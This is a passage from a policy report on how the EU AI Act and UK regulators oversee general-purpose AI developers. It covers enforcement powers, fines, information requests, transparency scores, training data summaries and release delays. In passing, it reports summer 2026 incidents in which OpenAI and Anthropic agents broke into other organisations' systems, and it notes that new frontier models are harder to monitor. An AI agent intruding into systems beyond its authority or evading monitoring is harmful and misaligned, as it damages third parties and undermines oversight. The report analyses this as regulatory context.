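The answers for the four incidents depend on which rules apply. The UK column covers the duties of OpenAI and Anthropic as developers of the models, but not any duties of the organisations whose systems the models entered.

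| Incident | EU AI Act | Code of Practice | UK law before any regulations on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A report if the Act covered the models and the intrusion caused a listed harm | Initial report within 5 days | No report |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | The same test, with a stronger case for any model already on the EU market | Initial report within 5 days if the breaches were serious | No report |
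| German wiki | Probably no report, because nobody has shown a listed harm | Probably a near miss to track | No report |
| RubyGems | No report on OpenAI's account; a report if the agents caused a listed harm | A near miss if an attack failed; a report within 5 days if it led to a serious breach | No report |

The Code is the clearest on reporting, partly because its commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle. But a company can leave the Code, and would then have to comply only with the Act, which defines serious incidents more narrowly and leaves the reporting deadline undefined.

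New UK regulations could change the last column only if they applied to model developers and covered the type of incident. A rule limited to disruption of essential UK services would not have required a report of the Hugging Face intrusion unless it had affected such a service. To cover all four incidents, the regulations would have to require developers to report when an agent escapes their control, even if it causes no damage in the UK.

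## How the duties are enforced

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able, through the AI Office, to demand information, examine models, require changes and impose fines. By 6 December it had used only its power to demand information. British regulators can also question and fine a model developer, and some of their maximum fines are higher than the Commission's. But each can act only under the laws it already enforces, and none of those laws deals specifically with dangerous AI capabilities.

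### How a case starts

The AI Office prefers to talk to a provider before using its formal powers. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may go further when they are not enough. These dialogues were often not enough in the year before enforcement. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data.

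Downstream developers can start a case by complaining under Article 89. If the Lyon recruitment company asked a provider for documentation and got no answer, it could complain through a channel the European Commission opened for this purpose. It would have to describe the facts, name the provisions it thinks the provider has breached and give its reasons. Article 89 sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond.

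Other people have fewer options. The Commission's public complaint tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not the models inside them. The Lisbon writer could use it to complain about a developer's chatbot, but not about a missing training data summary. She could still write to the AI Office about the summary, but it does not have to reply or act.

The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. A highly capable distilled model below the compute threshold would be an obvious candidate for an alert. An alert does not oblige the Office to act, but it can justify examining the model.

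### Requests for information and evaluations

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to check compliance. It could ask the Rotterdam company for the records behind the model report, such as each volunteer's result in the biological test. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for wrong or misleading answers.

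If a provider's answers are not sufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may appoint outside experts. When it asks a provider for access, it must give reasons.

The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules on evaluations allowed the Commission to require several kinds of access, which are useful for different purposes:

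- Through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, testers can see how the model behaves for customers.
- With the model's weights (its parameters), they can retrain it to stop refusing and find out what it could do for a thief.
- With the source code, they can check how the provider's filters work.
- On the provider's own servers, they can run large tests without moving the weights, which reduces the risk of theft.

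The AI Office could repeat the Rotterdam company's biological test on a version of the model without safeguards, instead of relying on the company's score of 43%. Repeating the test would require volunteers, a laboratory and several weeks.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not expressly rule this out, but whether the Act covers unreleased models is disputed. The Commission's legal basis for evaluating a model is much stronger once the model is on sale.

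### Changes, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider meet its duties on documentation, copyright and EU representation, or take measures to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

The Commission can ask for missing documentation without examining the model, but it can require new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. If the AI Office lacks the staff to evaluate a model, it therefore cannot require new safeguards. Article 93 does not attach the same condition to withdrawal, but the Commission must show that any measure is necessary and appropriate, and it would struggle to justify a withdrawal without strong technical evidence.

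A provider can avoid such a request by offering commitments. The Rotterdam company, for instance, might promise to give its model's hacking tools only to vetted customers. As Christoph explains, the Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases. Binding commitments can reduce a risk sooner than a contested decision would, but only if someone checks that the company keeps them.

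### How large a fine could be

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of $402.8 billion for 2025. The Commission could therefore fine it up to 3% of that in 2026, or about $12.1 billion. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed limit of €15 million is higher than the 3% limit, so a company with €100 million in sales could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change them.

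Article 101 applies the same 3% cap to companies that refuse information or access as to those that breach the main duties. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures appear in Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities.

The Commission can impose a fine without first using its other powers. Anyone can see whether a provider has published a training data summary, so a case about a missing one would need little investigation, while one about inadequate risk assessment could require months of technical work.

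Actual fines will probably be far below the maximum. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of turnover. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under that law, €120 million against the social network X, two years after opening the case.

### Procedure, time limits and access to the file

The European Commission has adopted separate rules on how it evaluates models and conducts cases that may lead to a fine. They took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must select outside experts by a set procedure. Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it the preliminary findings, and the provider can reply in writing and ask to see the evidence. The rules also protect confidential information and limit how long the Commission has to act.

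On 12 October the Commission published another draft regulation, which is easy to confuse with the August rules. It covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model. If the Rotterdam company sold such a chatbot, the August rules would apply to a case about its model report, and the October rules would apply to a case about its failure to tell users they were talking to a machine.

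*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the October draft, which would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Suppose the chatbot broke the rules until 1 March 2027. The Commission would normally have until 1 March 2032 to impose a fine. Taking one of the six steps on 1 February 2031 would extend the deadline to 1 February 2036, and later steps could extend it to 1 March 2037 at the latest.

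A long period lets a small regulator deal with urgent cases first. It also leaves a company uncertain for years about conduct involving a product it may no longer sell.

The October draft would let companies see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. This would protect trade secrets in the evidence, which might come from a competitor. It would also make technical evidence harder to contest, since an outside lawyer may miss a flaw in a test that the company's engineers would spot at once. Consultation on the draft closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the regulation by the end of the year.

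The AI Office must publish its decisions on AI systems, including the companies' names and any penalties, under *Article 75d* in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the amended Act.

### The first letters

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which the Commission can send another request if a company does not reply, and a fine may follow if the company ignores that too.

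Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August what the Commission wanted to know:

- **Security:** how developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model.
- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators get, and what developers do with safety recommendations from outside.
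- **Monitoring:** how developers keep track of the ways people use a model after release.
- **Copyright:** how developers comply with EU copyright rules. These questions went to companies that had not published a training data summary or had not answered informal enquiries.

Accounts of the number of recipients differ. Euractiv wrote that more than 30 companies had received the copyright questions, and that certain developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions. A Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security or training, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission confirmed the figure on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*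 (2026). The safest reading is that more than 30 companies received letters in total, and that the Commission has not said how many received each set of questions.

The Commission did not publish a list of the companies that received letters. A letter was not an accusation, and companies that received none were not necessarily complying better. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Without a list, outsiders cannot check whether companies that refused to sign the Code of Practice receive more questions, as the Commission said they would.

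### OpenAI and Anthropic

On 1 September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, but confirmed that it had been in contact with both about cybersecurity. Virkkunen later confirmed that the Commission had sent requests to both companies and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), an agency report of 12 October. According to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny summarises, the AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient.

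Stanciuc dates these requests to October. The Commission has not given an exact date, and Virkkunen's confirmation shows only that it had sent them by 12 October.

In November a Commission spokesperson described requests for more information. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. OpenAI had acknowledged this about GPT-6 Astra.

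To answer these questions, a company has to account for its risk assessment as well as for what went wrong. If it says it has not changed the assessment since its agents broke into another organisation, it will have to explain why the old one is still adequate. If it says it has made large changes, the AI Office may ask why it did not make them earlier.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. If a case took as long as the one against X, a decision would come around the end of 2028, by which time the models involved would probably be obsolete. The Commission could obtain binding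 commitments much sooner.

### Whether the AI Office can do the job

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a parliamentary answer from Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Forty people is little more than one person for each company that received a letter in August. The Office has to read the companies' replies and review safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports. The 2026 Omnibus also gave it many AI systems to supervise. AISI, which has no regulatory work, has more than 100 technical specialists.

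Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced. He cites a study by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the 40-person safety unit does most of that work now, it would need to roughly quadruple. Pour Demain campaigns for full enforcement of the Act, so it has a reason to favour a bigger regulator. Staffing is a problem even if its figure is too high, because the Commission's power to require new safeguards depends on an evaluation, and a thorough evaluation of even one frontier model could occupy a large part of the unit for weeks.

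The AI Office can appoint outside experts, and the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the department the Office belongs to. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered the agency access to its Mythos model. But qualified evaluators are scarce, and many also work for the developers.

The Office is therefore better equipped to check documents than models. A small team can find missing summaries, late reports and contradictory answers. It will have more trouble showing that a developer's tests missed a dangerous capability, which is where an independent check would be most valuable. It could use its staff best by thoroughly evaluating the one or two riskiest models each year rather than examining every model briefly.

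### What British regulators can already demand

In Britain, three regulators have strong powers that can apply to model developers: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the CMA and Ofcom, which enforces the online safety rules.

| Regulator | What it can demand | What it can order | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Answers, documents, interviews and inspection of premises and equipment | Changes to the use of personal data, or an end to it | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
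| CMA | Answers and documents; tests by firms it has designated as especially powerful | An end to anti-competitive conduct or unfair treatment of consumers | 10% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches |
| Ofcom | Answers, documents, audits and tests of how a service works | Compliance with online safety duties; it can also ask a court to restrict access to a service | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

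UK fines can exceed the EU's. A developer with £2 billion in turnover could face up to £200 million from the CMA or Ofcom and £80 million from the ICO, but about £60 million under the AI Act. The UK's approach is weaker on AI safety because of what its laws cover, not the size of its penalties.

The ICO can act if a developer within its scope trains a model on personal data or handles such data in its products. British data protection law also requires a company to assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, so some AI products already need a risk assessment before launch. If the company cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead.

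In October 2023 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot in its Snapchat app, before launching it. Snap revised its assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. The chatbot stayed available throughout. The case concerned Snap's use of personal data, particularly children's, and not the abilities of the underlying OpenAI model.

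Enforcement can be harder against a developer abroad. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photographs of faces from the web, more than £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. A higher tribunal sided with the ICO in October 2025 and sent the case back, leaving the dispute unresolved more than three years after the fine.

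The CMA can investigate whether a developer has abused a dominant position or misled customers. If a company advertised its model as "independently tested for safety" when nobody outside the company had tested it, the CMA could demand the evidence and impose a fine without going to court. But consumer law does not require the company to commission a test, so it could comply by deleting the claim.

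The CMA has wider powers over firms it designates as having "strategic market status", meaning entrenched market power in a digital activity. It can require such a firm to carry out a particular test or demonstration. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search. The designation covers the AI-generated answers in Google's search results but not the separate Gemini assistant. The CMA could use this power to find out whether those answers favour Google's own services, for example, but not whether a Gemini model can help someone design a weapon.

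Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can also require a company to run tests that demonstrate how its algorithms work. A company must assess the risk of illegal content before it makes a significant change to its service, so a social network would have to assess that risk before launching a new image generator. But the Act was written for services where users share content or search the web, and it does not fit chatbots well. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot and shared on X. It said it could not investigate the creation of such images in the standalone Grok app, and ministers then promised to extend the Act to more chatbots.

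### What no British regulator can order

Suppose the London company from the earlier example plans to release its model on 4 October, and staff warn officials in September that the model may be able to attack hospital networks. The ICO could ask whether the company had trained the model on patients' records, and the CMA could ask whether the company's advertising was accurate. If the company offered the model through a service that the Online Safety Act covers, Ofcom could ask to see its assessment of illegal content.

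None of them could order the company to test the model's ability to attack a network, or to delay the release until it had. AISI could run that test only if the company agreed. If the ICO used its data protection powers to demand a cyberattack test that had nothing to do with personal data, the company could challenge the demand at a tribunal and would probably win.

A regulator might be able to act after an attack if, for instance, the company had failed to protect personal data. Its investigation would still concern that failure. The company might have no case to answer if the attackers used the model as any customer could and stole the data from the hospital's own systems.

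## What developers have disclosed and whether the rules delay releases

Most large developers published little about their models before the EU's duties began, and several published less in 2025 than in 2024. Since the duties began, the number of public training data summaries has risen from almost none to about 80, but most are vague. Companies have delayed or withheld some releases in Europe, mainly because of data protection law, which the UK also has.

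### How the Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other American universities have scored developers since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The Index has 100 indicators, each covering one piece of information about a company or its main model. A company gets a point for each item it makes public in enough detail.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, uses 34 indicators on what goes into a model (such as data, labour and compute), 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. The indicators include the amount of compute used in the final training run and the company's whistleblower policy.

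The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. For six others, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers searched public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. They may have been more open to begin with, but they could also use the report to publish information that no outsider could have found. Google wrote its own report, so Anthropic's score may be too low by comparison.

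### Results by company and topic

The 13 companies averaged 41 points.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Signed the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Yes |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | No |
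| Meta | 31 | −29 | No |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | No |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Yes |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | No |
| xAI | 14 | New | Safety chapter only |

Companies were most secretive about training data. On average, they scored 15% for basic facts about the data, such as its size and languages, and 26% for compute. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Companies scored much higher on their rules for users (69%) and on safeguards for products built on their models (75%).

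Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

Developers can use good test results to sell a model, but disclosing their data sources can expose them to copyright lawsuits. Google also told the researchers that compute figures, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors. IBM earned every point for data and compute, which shows that full disclosure is possible, but it had less to lose by disclosing. It mainly sells to businesses that want to know where a model came from, and it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million,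 far less than a frontier model costs.

### The trend since 2023

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the rest became stricter. For instance, a company could earn a point in earlier editions with a vague description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

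Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The group of companies also changed, and two of the four newly scored companies, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last.

The average score of the six companies that have appeared in all three editions rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, although the latest test was harder. AI21 Labs and Amazon account for most of that rise, while Meta's score fell by 23 points over the two years and OpenAI's fell by 13.

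Some of the decline since 2024 is real. OpenAI named its compute supplier in 2024 but not in 2025, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. These examples are better evidence of growing secrecy than the 17-point fall in the average.

The Index cannot yet show the effect of the EU duties, because it scored the companies' main models as of May 2025, before the duties began. It also counts only public information, so a developer could give the AI Office every document the Act requires and still score poorly.

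### Training data summaries

The public training data summary is the easiest EU duty for outsiders to check, and few developers complied with it at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series, all released after the duty began. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data.

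*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries from any provider by 12 January 2026. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published one.

The number of public summaries rose sharply around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued the count. On 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's powers took effect, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) listed 39 summaries and 20 models that seemed to need one but had none. By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries and 46 models without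 one.

The lab found summaries for 66% of the models on its list in August and 63% in December. Neither figure is a true compliance rate. The 80 summaries include some for old Microsoft models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which do not need one until August 2027. The 46 models without a summary may include variants that another model's summary covers. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both came from the same pre-training run, one summary might be enough, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

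Google has the most models on the missing list, with 14, followed by Anthropic with six. IBM has four and Writer has two. The lab found none of the required summaries from either IBM or Writer, although they ranked first and second in the Transparency Index.

### How good the summaries are

Blankvoort and colleagues developed a method for grading summaries, with 242 checks that cover each part of the Commission's template and the document as a whole. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the summary, understand it and use it to exercise their rights.

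| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

By early December the lab had graded 64 summaries. All 17 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went mainly to small European developers and public projects. Developers that train mostly on public datasets have an easier task because they can name and link to their sources.

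In August the lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it scraped, although the template asks for the most heavily scraped domains, so the Lisbon writer in the earlier example could not have found even the newspaper that reprinted her article. Most providers said they used the web archive Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up the pages they had trained on. Mistral had not named its crawler, which made it harder to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

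Many summaries were also hard to find. The lab found OpenAI's summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the company's model documentation.

The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the Act, and the AI Office may accept a summary that the lab marks down. The lab cannot compare a commercial developer's summary with the training data, so even an A+ does not prove that the summary is accurate. Missing domains and crawler names are stronger evidence of poor compliance than the letter grades, because anyone can find these gaps by checking the summary against the template.

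### Whether companies kept their Seoul promises

Twenty companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by February 2025, the deadline for publishing their safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that 12 companies had published a framework by May 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had still not published one, including all three Chinese signatories.

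*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists only six companies that broke the promise: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed but are not among the 12 companies with frameworks, so they probably account for the difference.

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They rated each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than vague ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

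The researchers deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to develop, so these scores do not mean that Anthropic does only a third of what safety requires. A more realistic target might be 54%, the score a company would earn if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and none had a proper process for finding new kinds of risk. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. The EU's Code calls for all three, so it goes well beyond what most companies had promised voluntarily.

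A developer can break or withdraw even a specific promise, as xAI did. xAI said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. The draft framework also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber evaluations. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing the model.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contain, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and at least one of the researchers helped develop the standard they used. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether these ties affected the results. The study does not cover later revisions, such as the framework Anthropic released in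 February 2026.

The ranking also depends heavily on the method. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looked at the companies' wider safety work as well as their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

### Comparing binding and voluntary duties

The eight companies that signed the EU's Code, including xAI, averaged 45 points in the Transparency Index, and the five other companies averaged 34. Without IBM, the gap shrinks from 11 points to 4. The Code cannot have caused the gap, because the companies had submitted their reports to the Index before the Code appeared in July 2025. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. One of the Index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped to write the Code, though Wan and colleagues agree that the Code had little effect on the scores.

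Judging by published documents, developers at first complied better with the voluntary, unenforceable Seoul commitment than with the EU's legal duty. Three months after the Seoul deadline, 12 of 20 signatories had published what they promised. Four months after the EU duty began, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published no meaningful training data summary for their latest models.

Timing partly explains why the leading developers were slow to publish summaries. Companies had nine months to write a safety framework, but the Commission published its template for summaries only nine days before the duty took effect. The Commission could not fine anyone for another year. Once it could, the leading developers caught up. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have all now published at least one summary.

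The law very probably caused much of this increase. The summaries follow an EU template, and companies had little other reason to write them in that form. Meta and DeepSeek published summaries although neither had signed the Code. The size of the effect is less certain, because companies also released more models during 2026 and the lab may have become better at finding summaries. Some developers might have published similar information anyway in a different format.

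Publicity can also prompt disclosure without a law. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, some of them specifically for the Index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly.

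Comparing the EU with the UK would not isolate the effect of the law either, because the same companies sell in both places and people in the UK can also read the summaries published for the EU. A better study would compare models that reached the EU market shortly before and after 2 August 2025, since the older ones do not need a summary until 2027. The confidential documents are harder to study because outsiders cannot count the model reports that the AI Office receives or judge how complete they are.

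### Delays in the EU and the UK

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the most detailed study of whether regulation keeps new models out of Europe. It covers 375 language model releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each release with its American launch and used public sources to identify the most likely reason for any delay.

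They found that 11% of the releases (roughly 41) came late to the EU or never arrived, compared with 7% (roughly 26) for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages. The total of 68 is close to the sum of the EU and UK figures, so a model that was late in both places probably counts twice.

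Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where developers wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, so the researchers attribute the EU's higher rate to tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law had delayed a release. Euronews (2026) reports that companies also blame the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, for delays, depending on the product. The two accounts are compatible because the Digital Markets Act regulates services such as app stores and search engines, and is therefore more likely to delay an AI feature in one of them than a model release.

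Most of the delays did not affect the best model available at the time. The UK never had to wait for the model ranked highest on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the web app there 71 days late. European software companies could still build on that model from the first day, because Anthropic opened API access in Europe and the United States at the same time.

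Delays have also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. They did limit some models to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation is.

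### How far the delay figures can be trusted

The 11% figure combines models that arrived late with models that never arrived, although a missing model matters much more to customers than a late one. The causes are also uncertain, because companies rarely explain a delay in full and may blame a regulator rather than admit that a product was not ready. The study covers only four companies, all large and American, so it would not show whether small developers without legal departments avoid Europe altogether.

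The study period also ended too early to test the AI Act properly. The duties on model providers applied for only the last ten months of the eight years studied, and the Commission could not enforce them until after that period. The lack of evidence against the Act up to May 2026 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of possible fines since August. For instance, a developer might now hold back a model while it finishes its risk assessment.

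*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites the UK figure of 7% as evidence that regulatory friction already delays British access to frontier models. But the UK had no AI statute in that period, and GovAI found that the main friction came from data protection law.

ACT, a technology trade association, surveyed small technology firms and estimates that those in the EU and the UK lose an average of €94,000 to €322,000 per firm each year because of late AI models and product launches. Six in ten said they faced delayed access to frontier models. This is much higher than GovAI's 11%, but the figures measure different things, since one late release can affect thousands of firms. ACT's estimate is weak evidence about the cost of AI regulation because it relies on firms' own answers and ACT's members have an interest in lighter rules. It also covers customers'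 losses, not what developers spend on compliance.

### What compliance costs a developer

There seems to be no credible estimate of what the EU duties cost a model developer, but the Transparency Index gives some idea of how much work documentation takes. Companies had four weeks to report on all 100 indicators, or up to six on request, and seven did so. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Small developers such as Pleias have written excellent training data summaries, so the summary cannot be prohibitively expensive, at least for a developer that uses mostly public data.

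If two specialists, each costing $200,000 a year, spent three months on an ordinary model's documentation, copyright policy and training data summary, the work would cost roughly $100,000. That is 1% of the $10 million that IBM spent on its Granite model.

Complying with the duties for systemic-risk models takes many more people. If a developer assigned 20 specialists at $300,000 each for a year and paid outside evaluators $2 million, it would spend $8 million. That is 8% of the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.8% of the cost of a $1 billion one. The staff numbers and fees are assumptions, but the largest developers can afford these duties most easily.

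The Act raises a company's costs only by requiring work the company wasn't already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks and used outside testers before the Act required anything, so they would have less new work than a company starting from nothing. A company may also spend more on its first report than on later ones if the first is poorly organised.

Some developers may worry more about lawsuits than paperwork. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright case brought by authors. A developer that fears a claim that large has a strong reason to keep its training-data summary vague, even if a detailed one would cost almost nothing to write. But the settlement compensates authors for how Anthropic obtained their work, so it should not be counted as a cost of disclosure.

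### What nobody has measured

The existing studies count documents and assess their contents, but do not show how often people use them. A simple survey could measure how many writers have used a summary to make a copyright claim, or how many downstream developers have changed a product after reading a model's documentation. Repeating GovAI's study with releases since August 2026 would also help.

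Nobody seems to have measured whether disclosure reduces harm. Measuring it would be hard because serious harm is rare, a company that reports more incidents may just be more honest, and developers have different customers. If IBM's models caused less harm than xAI's, the reason could be that IBM sells mostly to businesses, rather than its higher transparency score (95, against 14 for xAI).

The incidents of summer 2026 show why the question is hard to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the four companies in the Index that published risk test results when they released their models, yet agents from both later broke into other organisations' systems. Publishing the results did not prevent this, but a more secretive developer could have had the same accident without telling anyone and would look safer in any count of known incidents.

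Researchers could start with a smaller question by giving one group of product teams a model's full documentation and another group only the basic facts, then comparing how many faults each group finds before launch. This would test whether fuller documentation helps companies build safer products, but not whether it prevents a rare disaster such as a major cyberattack.

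## Why require transparency, and whether the UK should make it law

Governments give several reasons for making AI developers disclose information. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and other people bear most of the harm if a model proves dangerous. Business customers need facts from developers to meet their duties, and copyright owners need them to enforce their rights. Ministers also want evidence early enough to act on it. Each of these reasons faces a serious objection, and British politicians have been arguing since September 2026 about whether to pass a law at all.

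### What only the developer knows

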